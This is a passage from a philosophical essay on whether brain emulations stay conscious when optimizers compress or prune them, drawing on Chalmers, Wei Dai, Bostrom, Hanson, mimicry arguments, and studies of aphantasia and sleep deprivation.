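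Shanahan illustrates the awkwardness by supposing that Tononi himself unknowingly undergoes the replacement. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious. If he learned that his brain was a digital simulation, he would probably give up the theory rather than deny his own consciousness. Shanahan argues that the original Tononi has no better grounds for certainty, because the twins make the same claims through equivalent causal chains and a high Φ plays no part in producing anyone's claim to be conscious.

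A defender can answer that the original's certainty is part of his experience, and that the twin says the same words without any certainty. Chalmers treats a wholly unconscious Robot the same way, since it has no conscious subject who could be mistaken. This answer doesn't help with the people in the middle of the series, who are conscious and mistaken.

Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while his brain is a simulation, with the memory erased before he returns to his biological brain. Shanahan expects that even a committed defender of the theory would refuse. But a refusal would show little about the theory, because someone 95 percent sure of it would still face a 5 percent chance of real torture, which is a good reason to turn down the money.

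### What each theory requires an edit to keep

Other theories of consciousness focus on what the brain does with information. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Its supporters usually describe the workspace as a network with dense feedback, but Doerig and colleagues sketch one without feedback, in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read them at any layer. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in that state, and an unfolded network could do this too.

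An engineer can't satisfy these theories by checking outputs alone, since a lookup table might have neither a workspace nor any representation of its own states. But they would permit many edits that integrated information theory rules out for a conscious machine:

| Theory | What an edit has to keep | Does experience survive unfolding? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware, including silent parts that could become active | No |
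| Recurrent processing | Signals from later stages of perception back to earlier ones | No |
| Global workspace | The sharing of information among many processes | Yes, unless the theory requires feedback itself |
| Higher-order | The system's representations of its own mental states | Yes, if those representations remain |

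## Compressing the whole program while its answers stay the same

An automatic optimizer could treat the whole emulation as a single block, instead of simplifying one circuit or loop at a time, and search for any smaller program that gives the same answers. People who debate optimized uploads on internet forums have mostly worried about this kind of edit. The worry goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who raised it in conversation. He imagined an upload that truthfully says "I'm conscious", which an optimizer gradually shortens into a tiny program that only prints those words.

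The argument can be set out like this:

1. The upload is conscious.
2. Each step makes the program smaller and leaves its behavior the same.
3. The last program only prints "I'm conscious".
4. A program that only prints a sentence isn't conscious.
5. So consciousness disappears somewhere in the series, although the behavior never changes.
6. So keeping an upload's behavior the same doesn't guarantee that it stays conscious.

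Chalmers also starts with a conscious subject and makes many small changes, but he reasons in the opposite direction. People disagree about whether Robot is conscious, and Chalmers argues that it must be, because otherwise someone like Joe would exist at an intermediate stage. In Wei Dai's series, everyone agrees that the last program has no experience, so the only question is where the experience was lost. The two arguments are compatible, because judgment and experience could disappear together in Wei Dai's series, as Chalmers said of Bishop's robot.

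Some people conclude that an upload may have lost its consciousness before the first edit, because uploading is already a kind of compression that replaces the chemistry inside each neuron with a short formula. One reply is that uploading happens only once, so it is easy to compare the person before and after, whereas hundreds of small edits could add up unnoticed. But this would compare only behavior, and the argument is that we can't rely on behavior. A better reply is that the fading qualia argument applies to a good scan, because it keeps the organization of the neurons, but not to an optimizer that is free to discard that organization.

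### One question or every question

The argument is flawed because it uses "the same behavior" in two senses. The tiny program prints "I'm conscious" even when asked what it had for breakfast, whereas the upload would answer the question. If step 2 requires the same behavior in every possible situation, the series can never reach the tiny program. If step 2 requires only the same answer to "Are you conscious?", the series can reach the tiny program, but the steps destroy almost everything the upload could do, so it is unsurprising that they destroy consciousness too.

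McDermott (2013) similarly argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that philosophers who claim a trivial program could pass for a person must mean a program that covers every conversation, not some vaguely imagined set of tricks.

Someone could try to rescue the argument by limiting which situations count instead. Suppose an upload has ten seconds left to run. It will say very little, and probably nothing about consciousness, so a very short program could produce the same outputs. Yet few people would agree that the optimizer may delete the upload's experience. The natural answer is that the upload's *potential* responses matter, including answers to questions nobody has time to ask. So anyone who uses the stricter meaning to exclude the tiny program has to count situations that never arise, as Chalmers does when he makes counterfactual sensitivity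 part of functional organization.

In practice, an engineer can test only a tiny share of those situations. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on lookup tables, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calculates that there are 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup> possible conversations of twenty remarks, if each remark has ten words from a vocabulary of 850.

An engineer who compares only total scores can miss changes in individual answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared an artificial neural network with 27 billion adjustable numbers to a compressed copy that stores most of those numbers in about 4 bits each instead of 16, which reduces the file from 54 gigabytes to 17. On 31,275 questions, each answered by picking from a fixed list, the copy got just six fewer right, but about 1,000 of its answers were different. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had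 got right, got 430 right that the original had got wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other cases where the answer changed. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this. In a sample of 2,400 questions, restarting the uncompressed network in the same software changed no answers, while compressing it changed 84.

The overlap could in principle be much smaller. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove that two models that each answer 60 percent of the questions correctly may both be right on as few as 20 percent of them. Likewise, an operator who checked only that an emulation's score on a memory test stayed the same could end up with an emulation that remembered different things.

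Comparing the answers one by one is better, but it can still miss small changes. As Blagojevich and Sunderland note, finding no changed answers among 2,400 is consistent with a true rate of change of up to about 0.15 percent. That rate is harmless for a single edit, but if each of 500 edits changed a random 0.15 percent of an emulation's answers, only about 47 percent (0.9985<sup>500</sup>) would be left unchanged by every edit.

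### How long a complete program would have to be

An estimate of human memory shows how far the tiny program is from matching a person in every situation. The Python command that prints "I'm conscious" is 22 bytes, or 176 bits. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how many bits people store in long-term memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method.

Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short pieces of music, and took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how many questions could be answered correctly by guessing. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning and got close to two bits per second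 for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

Estimates based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, are at least ten thousand times higher. Landauer's figure is more useful here because it includes only what affects people's answers. If two people remember different things, some question will reveal the difference, so no single program can match them both. There are fewer than 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> programs of at most *n* bits. If people's memories can differ in 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> ways, nearly all of those possible people need a program of about a billion bits, which is more than five million times as long as the printing command.

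Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be far larger than the tiny program. The estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer stressed a related limit in the title of a follow-up article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A complete program would need those capacities too.

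However, these figures describe the whole program, and most of a billion bits could store vocabulary, faces and old addresses. They don't show that the part that produces talk about experience has to be large.

### Could the shortest complete program leave experience out?

Suppose an optimizer finds the shortest program that would respond as the person would in every possible situation. An input-output functionalist such as Pelczar would say that this program has the person's experiences. Everyone else has to ask whether such a program must contain the features that experience depends on.

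Two systems can produce the same behavior in different ways, so consciousness might produce a person's remarks about pain while something else produces the same remarks in the compressed program. One argument on the forums is that compression must preserve consciousness, because if an optimizer could remove it without changing any behavior, consciousness would have no effect on behavior and evolution could not have selected for it. This doesn't follow, just as a sail isn't useless because a motorboat can follow the same course.

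A more practical argument is that no mechanism without consciousness is likely to produce the same answers. One participant compared doing without it to driving to Los Angeles with every turn and stop programmed in advance and no feedback from the road. He added that biology is usually very efficient, so evolution probably wouldn't have produced consciousness if something simpler had been available. Others answered that evolution and a program optimizer work under different constraints. A brain has to grow from an embryo, run on little energy and react quickly, whereas an optimizer may only have to minimize the program's length. Consciousness could therefore be very important in people without being part of the shortest program that behaves like a person.

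Forum commenters also disagree about how much a program must contain to talk about experience. Some think the optimizer might need only a few stock responses, because humans have so little to say about consciousness. It could then handle the topic with something like Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly rephrased what the user typed. Others reply that a causal model usually takes less space than stored responses, so the optimizer would probably keep the structure that produces the experience of red.

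The second view seems more accurate for ordinary conversation. A program may be able to answer "Are you conscious?" with a stock phrase, but to answer "Is this headache sharper than the one you had on the train?" it needs detailed information about both headaches. It also needs information about how a headache affects concentration, temper and the wish to lie down. So a complete program would keep a great deal of information about the person's pains. Whether it would also *feel* them depends on whether having and using that information is enough, which theories of consciousness disagree about.

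Matching all of someone's behavior may also leave out part of their mind. Suppose a person in a closed room communicates only through a computer terminal and knows a secret she will never reveal, whatever anyone types. Someone who doesn't know the secret could behave in exactly the same way, so an optimizer that preserves only what appears on the terminal may delete the secret. In a second example, closer to experience, one person can picture four-dimensional objects, while another only claims to but knows the mathematics well enough to answer any question. An optimizer would keep whichever ability took up less space.

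Someone on the forums objected that a thought which could never influence behavior is impossible, because one can always be asked what one is thinking. But the woman in the room would lie if asked. A more convincing objection is that no real person's resolve is perfect, and exhaustion or alcohol might make her talk. However, an emulation connected only to a keyboard never gets tired or drunk unless its operator programs that in. Whether the optimizer has to preserve her secret therefore depends on which inputs and outputs count. The narrower the connection between an emulation and the world, the more of its mind an optimizer can remove without changing its behavior.

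### When the optimizer rewrites the judgments too

Chalmers's thought experiments don't settle the question, because they require the person's judgments to survive. In Blocky's case, the untouched rest of the brain guarantees this, but an optimizer that rewrites the whole program leaves no such part.

Suppose someone asks an emulation how its head feels. It attends to the pain, remembers yesterday's, judges that today's is worse, and decides to say so. The reply depends only on two numbers in memory, the pain levels for yesterday and today, so the optimizer replaces the whole process with a rule that prints "worse than yesterday" when today's number is higher. If the original judgment would also have made the emulation irritable an hour later, the optimizer adds a separate rule to reproduce the irritability.

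The new program always gives the right answer, but it may no longer judge anything. It compares two numbers, which some people would count as a very simple judgment. But most functionalists require a judgment to be a single state that interacts with other beliefs, and the program may have no such state. If it doesn't, the introspective accuracy premise gives no reason to think that the headache is still there. An engineer relying on Chalmers's argument would have to make the optimizer preserve the judgments as well as the answers, which would require knowing how to recognize judgments in the code.

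A language model can give the same answer after compression even when the reasoning it writes to support that answer is no longer correct. Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, let a model work through competition mathematics problems, compressed its memory of the reasoning, and had it write a final solution. They looked at cases in which the solution was sound before compression and the final answer was the same afterward. The written solution was no longer fully correct in 64.8 percent of these cases when the compression method discarded most of the memory, and in 4.2 percent when the method kept the whole memory at lower precision.

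A written solution is an output, so readers can check it for mistakes. An optimizer that preserved every output would have to preserve the solution too, but it could still change the unwritten steps that led to it. The difference between the two methods suggests that two compressed programs can give the same answer and still differ greatly in how much of the original reasoning they retain.

### What causes the reports

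If we can't tell from an emulation's answers whether it makes judgments, we can ask why it gives those answers. Yudkowsky asks this about a lookup table that produces the same statements about consciousness as a human would. A random table would almost certainly produce nonsense, so something must explain why this one sounds human. The obvious explanation is that someone ran a model of a human brain on every possible input and recorded the outputs. In that case, a conscious process is responsible for the table's answers. Yudkowsky compares the table to a cellphone, which produces statements about consciousness because a person is speaking at the other end of the line. If someone had instead searched an immense collection of random tables for one that sounded human, the explanation would be whatever guided the search.

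He claims that tracing talk about consciousness back to its source normally leads to something conscious, though it may not be the thing talking. He allows that someone could write an unconscious program that sounds human, since the writer would have chosen it for its resemblance to conscious people. He also thinks a table picked by pure chance would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs.

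This explains Wei Dai's tiny program, which prints "I'm conscious" because a conscious person once said so, relaying the sentence as a phone would. An operator could unintentionally make part of an emulation work the same way by storing its replies to common questions to save time. "Are you conscious?" could easily be one of the most common. The stored reply would be evidence only of the emulation's state on the day it first answered.

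A short program that could handle every conversation would have to work out nearly all its replies when someone asked, because a few hundred megabytes can hold only a negligible share of the replies to 10<sup>585</sup> conversations. If someone asked about a sunset that the original person never saw, the program would have no earlier description to pass on. Shortening a program that handles every conversation therefore makes it less like a phone. But we still don't know whether the process that works out the replies is conscious. The optimizer selected it because its answers matched those of a conscious emulation, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning that is enough to explain why it sounds conscious.

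### Whether a compressed emulation is a mimic

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop a rule for cases like this. Their standard example is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to look like the toxic monarch because of how predators react to monarchs. The viceroy's wing pattern is therefore poor evidence that it is toxic. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in the same sense. People say "hello" when they mean to greet someone, but the toy says it because a designer knew how children would react.

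Mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The receiver takes some visible feature of the model as a sign of a further trait, and the mimic has a similar feature because of how the receiver will react to the resemblance. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that this feature is not normally enough to infer that the mimic has the further trait. Many AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so those signs don't justify concluding that the systems are conscious. They may still be conscious, but showing this would take another argument.

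An unedited emulation doesn't seem to be a mimic. It complains of a headache because it works as a particular brain worked, and copying how something works isn't mimicry unless a receiver's reactions explain the resemblance. When an optimizer edits the emulation, the testers become receivers. The optimizer keeps an edit if they see the same answers as before, and they care about the answers because they take them as signs of the original person's mind. After one edit, nearly everything the emulation says still comes from the machinery copied from the brain, but after thousands, the best explanation of its answers may be that the optimizer rejected every version that answered differently.

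A similar change could happen in butterflies. Suppose predators check only the wing pattern of a toxic species, and making the toxin takes energy. Later generations might lose the toxin but keep the pattern, becoming mimics of their own ancestors. The mimicry would not begin in any particular generation, which fits Schwitzgebel and Pober's suggestion that mimicry can be a matter of degree. Each round of optimization would likewise strengthen the case for distrusting an emulation's reports.

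Still, a mimic can have the trait it appears to have. If the easiest way to produce the monarch's colors were to make a toxic chemical, viceroys would be toxic too. Schwitzgebel and Pober think this becomes more likely as the receiver becomes harder to fool. The obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, and a mimic could fool a godlike receiver only by acquiring the real trait. An optimizer that had to match a person in every possible situation, rather than pass a few thousand tests, would face a receiver almost that demanding. This is a good reason to expect that a program that met the stricter standard would have real memory and understanding, but it is a reason to expect experience only if experience depends on the same structures.

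*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic matches a person's behavior on every measure, it would be inconsistent to treat that behavior as evidence of consciousness in the person but not in the mimic. This objection would be fair if behavior were our only evidence. But an engineer also knows that the optimizer selected the program for its answers, and she can inspect the code to see how it produces them.

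## Removing faculties that the work does not need

An emulation that only does bookkeeping could lose its sense of smell, its daydreams and its dislike of repetitive work and still keep accurate accounts. Edits like these change what the emulation does, and they may remove much more of the person than edits that preserve all its behavior. They can also save at least as much computation, because a program that has to do less never needs to be larger.

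### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

Bostrom (2004) describes in *The Future of Human Evolution* how competition could lead uploads to give up their faculties voluntarily. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to isolate individual mental modules, such as arithmetic, and connect them with modules from other uploads. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so they spread. An upload with accounts to do then buys time on a shared arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own skill. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to read its goals and make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out to competitors.

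Even a small advantage could let uploads that outsource their thinking far outnumber the rest. If half of all uploads outsource, and their number grows 1 percent more than the others' in each round of copying, then after 500 rounds there are 1.01<sup>500</sup> ≈ 145 of them for every upload that does its own thinking. Bostrom points out that a population of uploads might double within days, so 500 rounds need not take long. The uploads that don't outsource might keep their numbers and lose only their share of the world's resources. He would still call that a disaster, because the resources could have supported worthwhile lives.

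Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that modules will work best in groups about as complex as a human mind. They might, for example if a math module has to be tailored to a particular language module, but the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons. The economy might instead consist of single modules and vast colonies of them. If none of these were conscious, a rich and technologically advanced society would have no one in it to benefit. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. He repeated the warning in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary for an online reading group, the book says that artificial minds may not be conscious in the long run if consciousness isn't the most effective way to earn wages.

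In Bostrom's milder scenario from 2004, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. He doubts that humor and music would survive just because they advertise an individual's qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they reproduce by copying. An auditing firm could also inspect an upload and certify its abilities more cheaply than the upload could demonstrate them by writing poems. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, and argues only that we can't be confident of avoiding them. If competition leads to one of them by default, he thinks only global coordination could prevent it, perhaps by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their faculties.

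The step from outsourcing to unconsciousness is the least secure part of the argument. Bostrom relies on analogies. Most people assume that a corporation has no consciousness of its own, and that a surgeon who removes a module causing epilepsy doesn't harm the module. These analogies make it plausible that a colony or a module could lack experience, but not that an upload would lose its own experience by using modules. Someone who uses a pocket calculator is no less conscious, although they miss the experience of carrying the one. On Chalmers's principle, the distance between modules doesn't matter either, provided they exchange the same signals as the corresponding parts of the original brain. An upload could still lose experiences if a shared module leaves something out. For example, an executive module that returns only decisions may leave the upload with nothing to deliberate about.

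### Hanson's more human emulations

The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations, which he calls "ems", to stay much closer to the people they came from. In *The Age of Em*, his book about their economy, he assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that no one can usefully reorganize an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. An employer might then be unable to remove a worker's boredom without also losing her good judgment.

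This is a reasonable expectation about redesigning minds, but removing parts of them takes less understanding. An optimizer could delete one small part after another and keep each deletion that left the bookkeeping intact. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That now looks doubtful, since AI systems already do a lot of skilled work while no one has emulated even a fly's brain. If the first ems can use capable AI modules, they can outsource their arithmetic and writing without anyone understanding how a brain does either.

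Hanson is also more optimistic about how ems would live. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that even poor ems could have luxurious surroundings and avoid pain, hunger and sickness if they wanted to. Another participant replied that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who put their whole mental capacity into their jobs. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't be too distracting. But if enjoying the surroundings takes any computation, an employer can save money by removing the capacity to enjoy them.

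Hanson says less about whether ems are conscious. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. In a comment there that June, Hanson called it "a bizarrely numerological moral theory" to think that only creatures made of particular atoms are conscious or matter morally. This is a reply to people who object to any mind in silicon, but Bostrom isn't one of them. Hanson also advises anyone disturbed by such a future to look at it from its typical residents' point of view before rejecting it. This is good advice if the residents have strange values, but it doesn't help if they aren't conscious and so have no point of view.

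### Fading when function changes

Chalmers's arguments don't show that an emulation's experience would survive these edits. His principle of organizational invariance applies only to functional isomorphs of the original. An emulation that has lost its boredom behaves differently from the original, so it isn't an isomorph at any grain fine enough to determine behavior.

The thought experiments are also hard to adapt to edits that change function. Joe's case seems absurd because he reasons as well as ever yet is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. After a functional change, the subject may notice that an experience has faded and say so, or may lose the ability to judge it, and neither outcome conflicts with the introspective accuracy premise. The switch doesn't help either, because an emulation whose boredom was switched off during a dull task might well remark that the task had become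 less tedious.

Chalmers accepts that experience can fade if function changes along with it. His examples are a person falling asleep and the evolutionary series that leads from people back to trilobites, extinct sea animals with hard shells. An engineer could change an emulation in a similar way by removing fine distinctions between colors, then long-term planning, then memories of childhood, until it could still do accounts but had only the inner life of a trilobite. Its experience could fade throughout this process without the emulation ever becoming like Joe, who believes his faded experience is still vivid.

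A function-changing edit could also remove the expression of an unpleasant experience but leave the experience itself. Chalmers rejected Searle's silent patient because nothing in an isomorph's brain could produce the patient's unspoken horror, but that reply depends on the brain's organization staying the same. Suppose an employer wants an emulated bookkeeper that never stops work out of boredom. An engineer could remove the process that produces boredom, or she could cut the connections through which it interrupts work and affects speech. The bookkeeper would behave the same way after either edit, but after the second it might still be bored and unable to do anything about it. To tell the two results apart, the engineer would have to look for internal activity of the kind that used to come before a complaint.

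### Why a changed organization doesn't prove a loss

Chalmers's principle gives only a sufficient condition for having the same experience, so it does not imply that an edited emulation has lost its experience, although people sometimes draw that conclusion. Anyone who learns a word or forgets a phone number changes their organization slightly and remains conscious. Even a large loss of function can leave a lot of experience. Dreamers hardly respond to the room around them, yet Chalmers notes that they are very likely having intense experiences.

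Deciding whether a particular faculty can be removed requires other evidence, and the best available is often a comparison with people who lack that faculty. People who lose their sense of smell still see, hear and feel pain, so someone who thinks that an emulation is conscious has good reason to expect it to stay conscious after the same loss. The comparison becomes less useful as edits accumulate, because no person has lost smell, imagery, boredom and an interest in other people at once and kept working. It is also less useful for reflection, the capacity to think about one's own mental states, because experience depends on such thoughts according to higher-order theories but not according to others.

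### A surveyor who lost his mind's eye

Whether an emulation would notice a missing faculty depends on whether it can still monitor that faculty. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (Zeman et al., 2010) describes MX, a man who suddenly became unable to form visual images at 65, just after a coronary angioplasty, a procedure that widens the heart's arteries. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture by a co-author of the study, MX had relied on imagery throughout his career as a quantity surveyor but could no longer picture his wife's face.

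The researchers gave MX a questionnaire that asks people to imagine things such as a landscape or a friend and rate each image from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal sight). He gave the lowest ratings, as the journalist Carl Zimmer (2010) reported in *Discover*. Yet he scored normally on standard tests of perception, visual memory and even visual imagery. Zimmer writes that MX correctly identified which letters of the alphabet have low-hanging tails, like g and j. He could also describe landmarks around Edinburgh in detail.

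A test of mental rotation showed a change that an engineer looking only at these scores would miss. Participants see two drawings of similar three-dimensional objects at different angles and decide whether the objects are the same. People usually take longer when the angle between the drawings is larger, as if they were turning one object in their mind. Ten men similar to MX in age and occupation showed this pattern, except that they were quicker again at 180 degrees. MX's response times rose up to 40 degrees and then stayed almost flat until 160. He was as accurate as the others but slower overall, and he said he was comparing the angles by eye.

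In brain scans, MX's activity was much like other people's when he looked at famous faces. When he tried to imagine things, he had less activity than they did toward the back of the brain and more toward the front. Zeman and colleagues concluded that he was using a different strategy.

The way MX's mind worked changed along with his experience, so he is not a real-life Joe. His case does show that someone can get the usual answers on a test of imagery without reporting the usual imagery, so a normal score is weak evidence of a normal experience. The claim that his images are gone still depends on his own report. The scans and response times don't rule out that he has images he can't detect, but they do make it unlikely that he had only become stricter about what counts as an image.

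MX noticed that he had lost his imagery because he could still tell whether he was picturing something and could remember having done so. After Zimmer's article appeared, more than twenty people told the researchers that they recognized themselves in it, but had lacked imagery all their lives. *Lives without imagery* (2015) describes them and names the condition aphantasia. If an operator deleted both an emulation's imagery and its memories of picturing things, the emulation would be in roughly their position. It could learn that other people have imagery and it doesn't, but it wouldn't remember losing it.

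Doctors have described other patients who lost their imagery after brain injuries. *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* reports one such case and notes that damage in many different places can cause the loss, and that the only other deficit that regularly accompanies it is a loss of visual dreams. A 2026 review, *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, says that routine tests of perception may miss the problem even when patients complain of it. An emulation's complaints could likewise reveal a loss that its test scores don't, as long as the edit hasn't affected its ability to complain.

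### Patients who deny that they are blind

Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers exempts them from the introspective accuracy premise because they aren't fully rational. They confabulate, or sincerely make things up, and a person whose belief-forming mechanisms are damaged might believe anything, even that he is Napoleon.

The exemption doesn't help an edited emulation, because the edit may damage how the emulation forms beliefs. If an engineer removed both its visual experience and its ability to monitor that experience, it might keep describing colors it no longer saw. Chalmers could accept this without giving up his premise, because the exemption covers such cases.

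The damage might also be narrower than Chalmers's Napoleon example suggests. An engineer could perhaps disable only the mechanism that checks whether visual experience is present, leaving a bookkeeper who reasons perfectly about everything else. To exclude this bookkeeper, Chalmers would have to count a subject as unimpaired only if each of its monitoring mechanisms works. His premise would then be close to the claim that introspection is accurate when it is working. That would still be enough for the argument about Joe if "working" means functioning as the original person's introspection did, but Block disputes that definition.

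What the patients experience is also uncertain. A blind person might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. He would then be wrong about what is in front of him and about where his experience comes from, but right that he was having a visual experience. His insistence that he can see is equally consistent with his having no visual experience at all.

### Two weeks of short nights

Healthy people can also fail to keep track of a gradual decline. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published an experiment on 48 adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned 35 to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed for 14 nights and kept the other 13 awake for three nights. Every two hours during the day, the participants took tests, including a ten-minute attention test on which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. They also rated how sleepy they felt.

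Lapses increased almost linearly in the groups that slept less. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's account of the results, says that after two weeks the 6-hour group was lapsing about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the 4-hour group about as often as people who had missed two. But rated sleepiness rose by only about 1 point on one standard scale, compared with more than 2 points after three nights awake. It also rose at similar rates in both groups, although their lapses increased at different rates.

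Most of the increase in sleepiness came early. The researchers fitted a curve on which the increase after *t* days is proportional to *t*<sup>θ</sup>, so θ = 1 gives a straight line and a smaller θ gives a curve that flattens. For sleepiness under short nights, θ was about 0.24. Therefore (1/14)<sup>0.24</sup>, or about 53 percent, of the two-week increase had happened after one day, compared with 7 percent on a straight line.

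The National Institutes of Health's *Sustained Reduced Sleep Can Have Serious Consequences* (2003) said that the participants were unaware of how impaired they were. The sleepiness ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because they measure how sleepy people felt, not how well they thought they were doing. Their sleepiness, which is itself an experience, may really have leveled off, in which case they described it correctly while their attention kept getting worse. Or it may have kept growing while they forgot what being fully awake was like and compared each day with the one before. The ratings fit both explanations, so the experiment shows that people's reports of how they feel can stop tracking what they can do, but not that anyone was wrong about an experience.

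Later research found a similar gap. *Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response* (Banks, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied 70 adults, 62 of whom spent two five-day periods with only 4 hours in bed a night. Lapses again rose almost in a straight line, while the rise in sleepiness ratings slowed sooner but didn't stop. Between the two periods, each participant had one night of anywhere from 0 to 12 hours in bed. Sleepiness ratings returned to normal after 8 hours or more, but lapses didn't, even after 12.

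Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, asked 182 people to rate their own performance on five kinds of test. Half of them had stayed awake the night before. Among rested participants, 68 percent of self-ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 51 percent among those who hadn't slept. As a group, then, the sleepless participants knew they were doing worse, but they were poor judges of their individual performance. Only 55 percent of their ratings put them on the correct side of the median, and guessing would give about 50 percent. But rested people managed only 59 percent, which is so close to chance that the method could show little further decline from sleep loss.

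A slow decline, such as hundreds of small edits would cause, may be harder to notice than a sudden one like MX's. There is some evidence for this, but it is mixed. Sundelin and colleagues cite an experiment in which three nights of short sleep made people less aware of their errors, while one night without any sleep did not. But participants in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* did realize that they were performing worse after losing some sleep.

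### Asking the emulation what is missing

An engineer could ask the emulation after every edit whether it has lost anything, and undo the edit if it says yes. This should catch losses like MX's. To guard against slow decline, she could have it compare its present state with detailed descriptions it recorded before the first edit, as well as with how it felt the previous week.

But asking the emulation whether it has lost anything also selects for losses it can't detect. Suppose an engineer tries 200 edits, of which 100 are harmless and 100 remove some faculty. Of the harmful edits, 90 leave the emulation able to notice the loss, and 10 also damage its ability to notice. The emulation complains about the 90, and the engineer undoes them. She keeps the other 110, including the 10 harmful ones, and won't find those by asking again.

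She could avoid this by leaving intact the monitoring processes and the memories they depend on, and pruning only other parts. A lack of complaints would then be evidence that nothing the emulation could monitor had disappeared. But monitoring also takes computation, and bookkeeping may need very little monitoring. An employer who wants the cheapest possible bookkeeper will have a reason to remove the monitoring, and the emulation would then be unable to say what else is missing.
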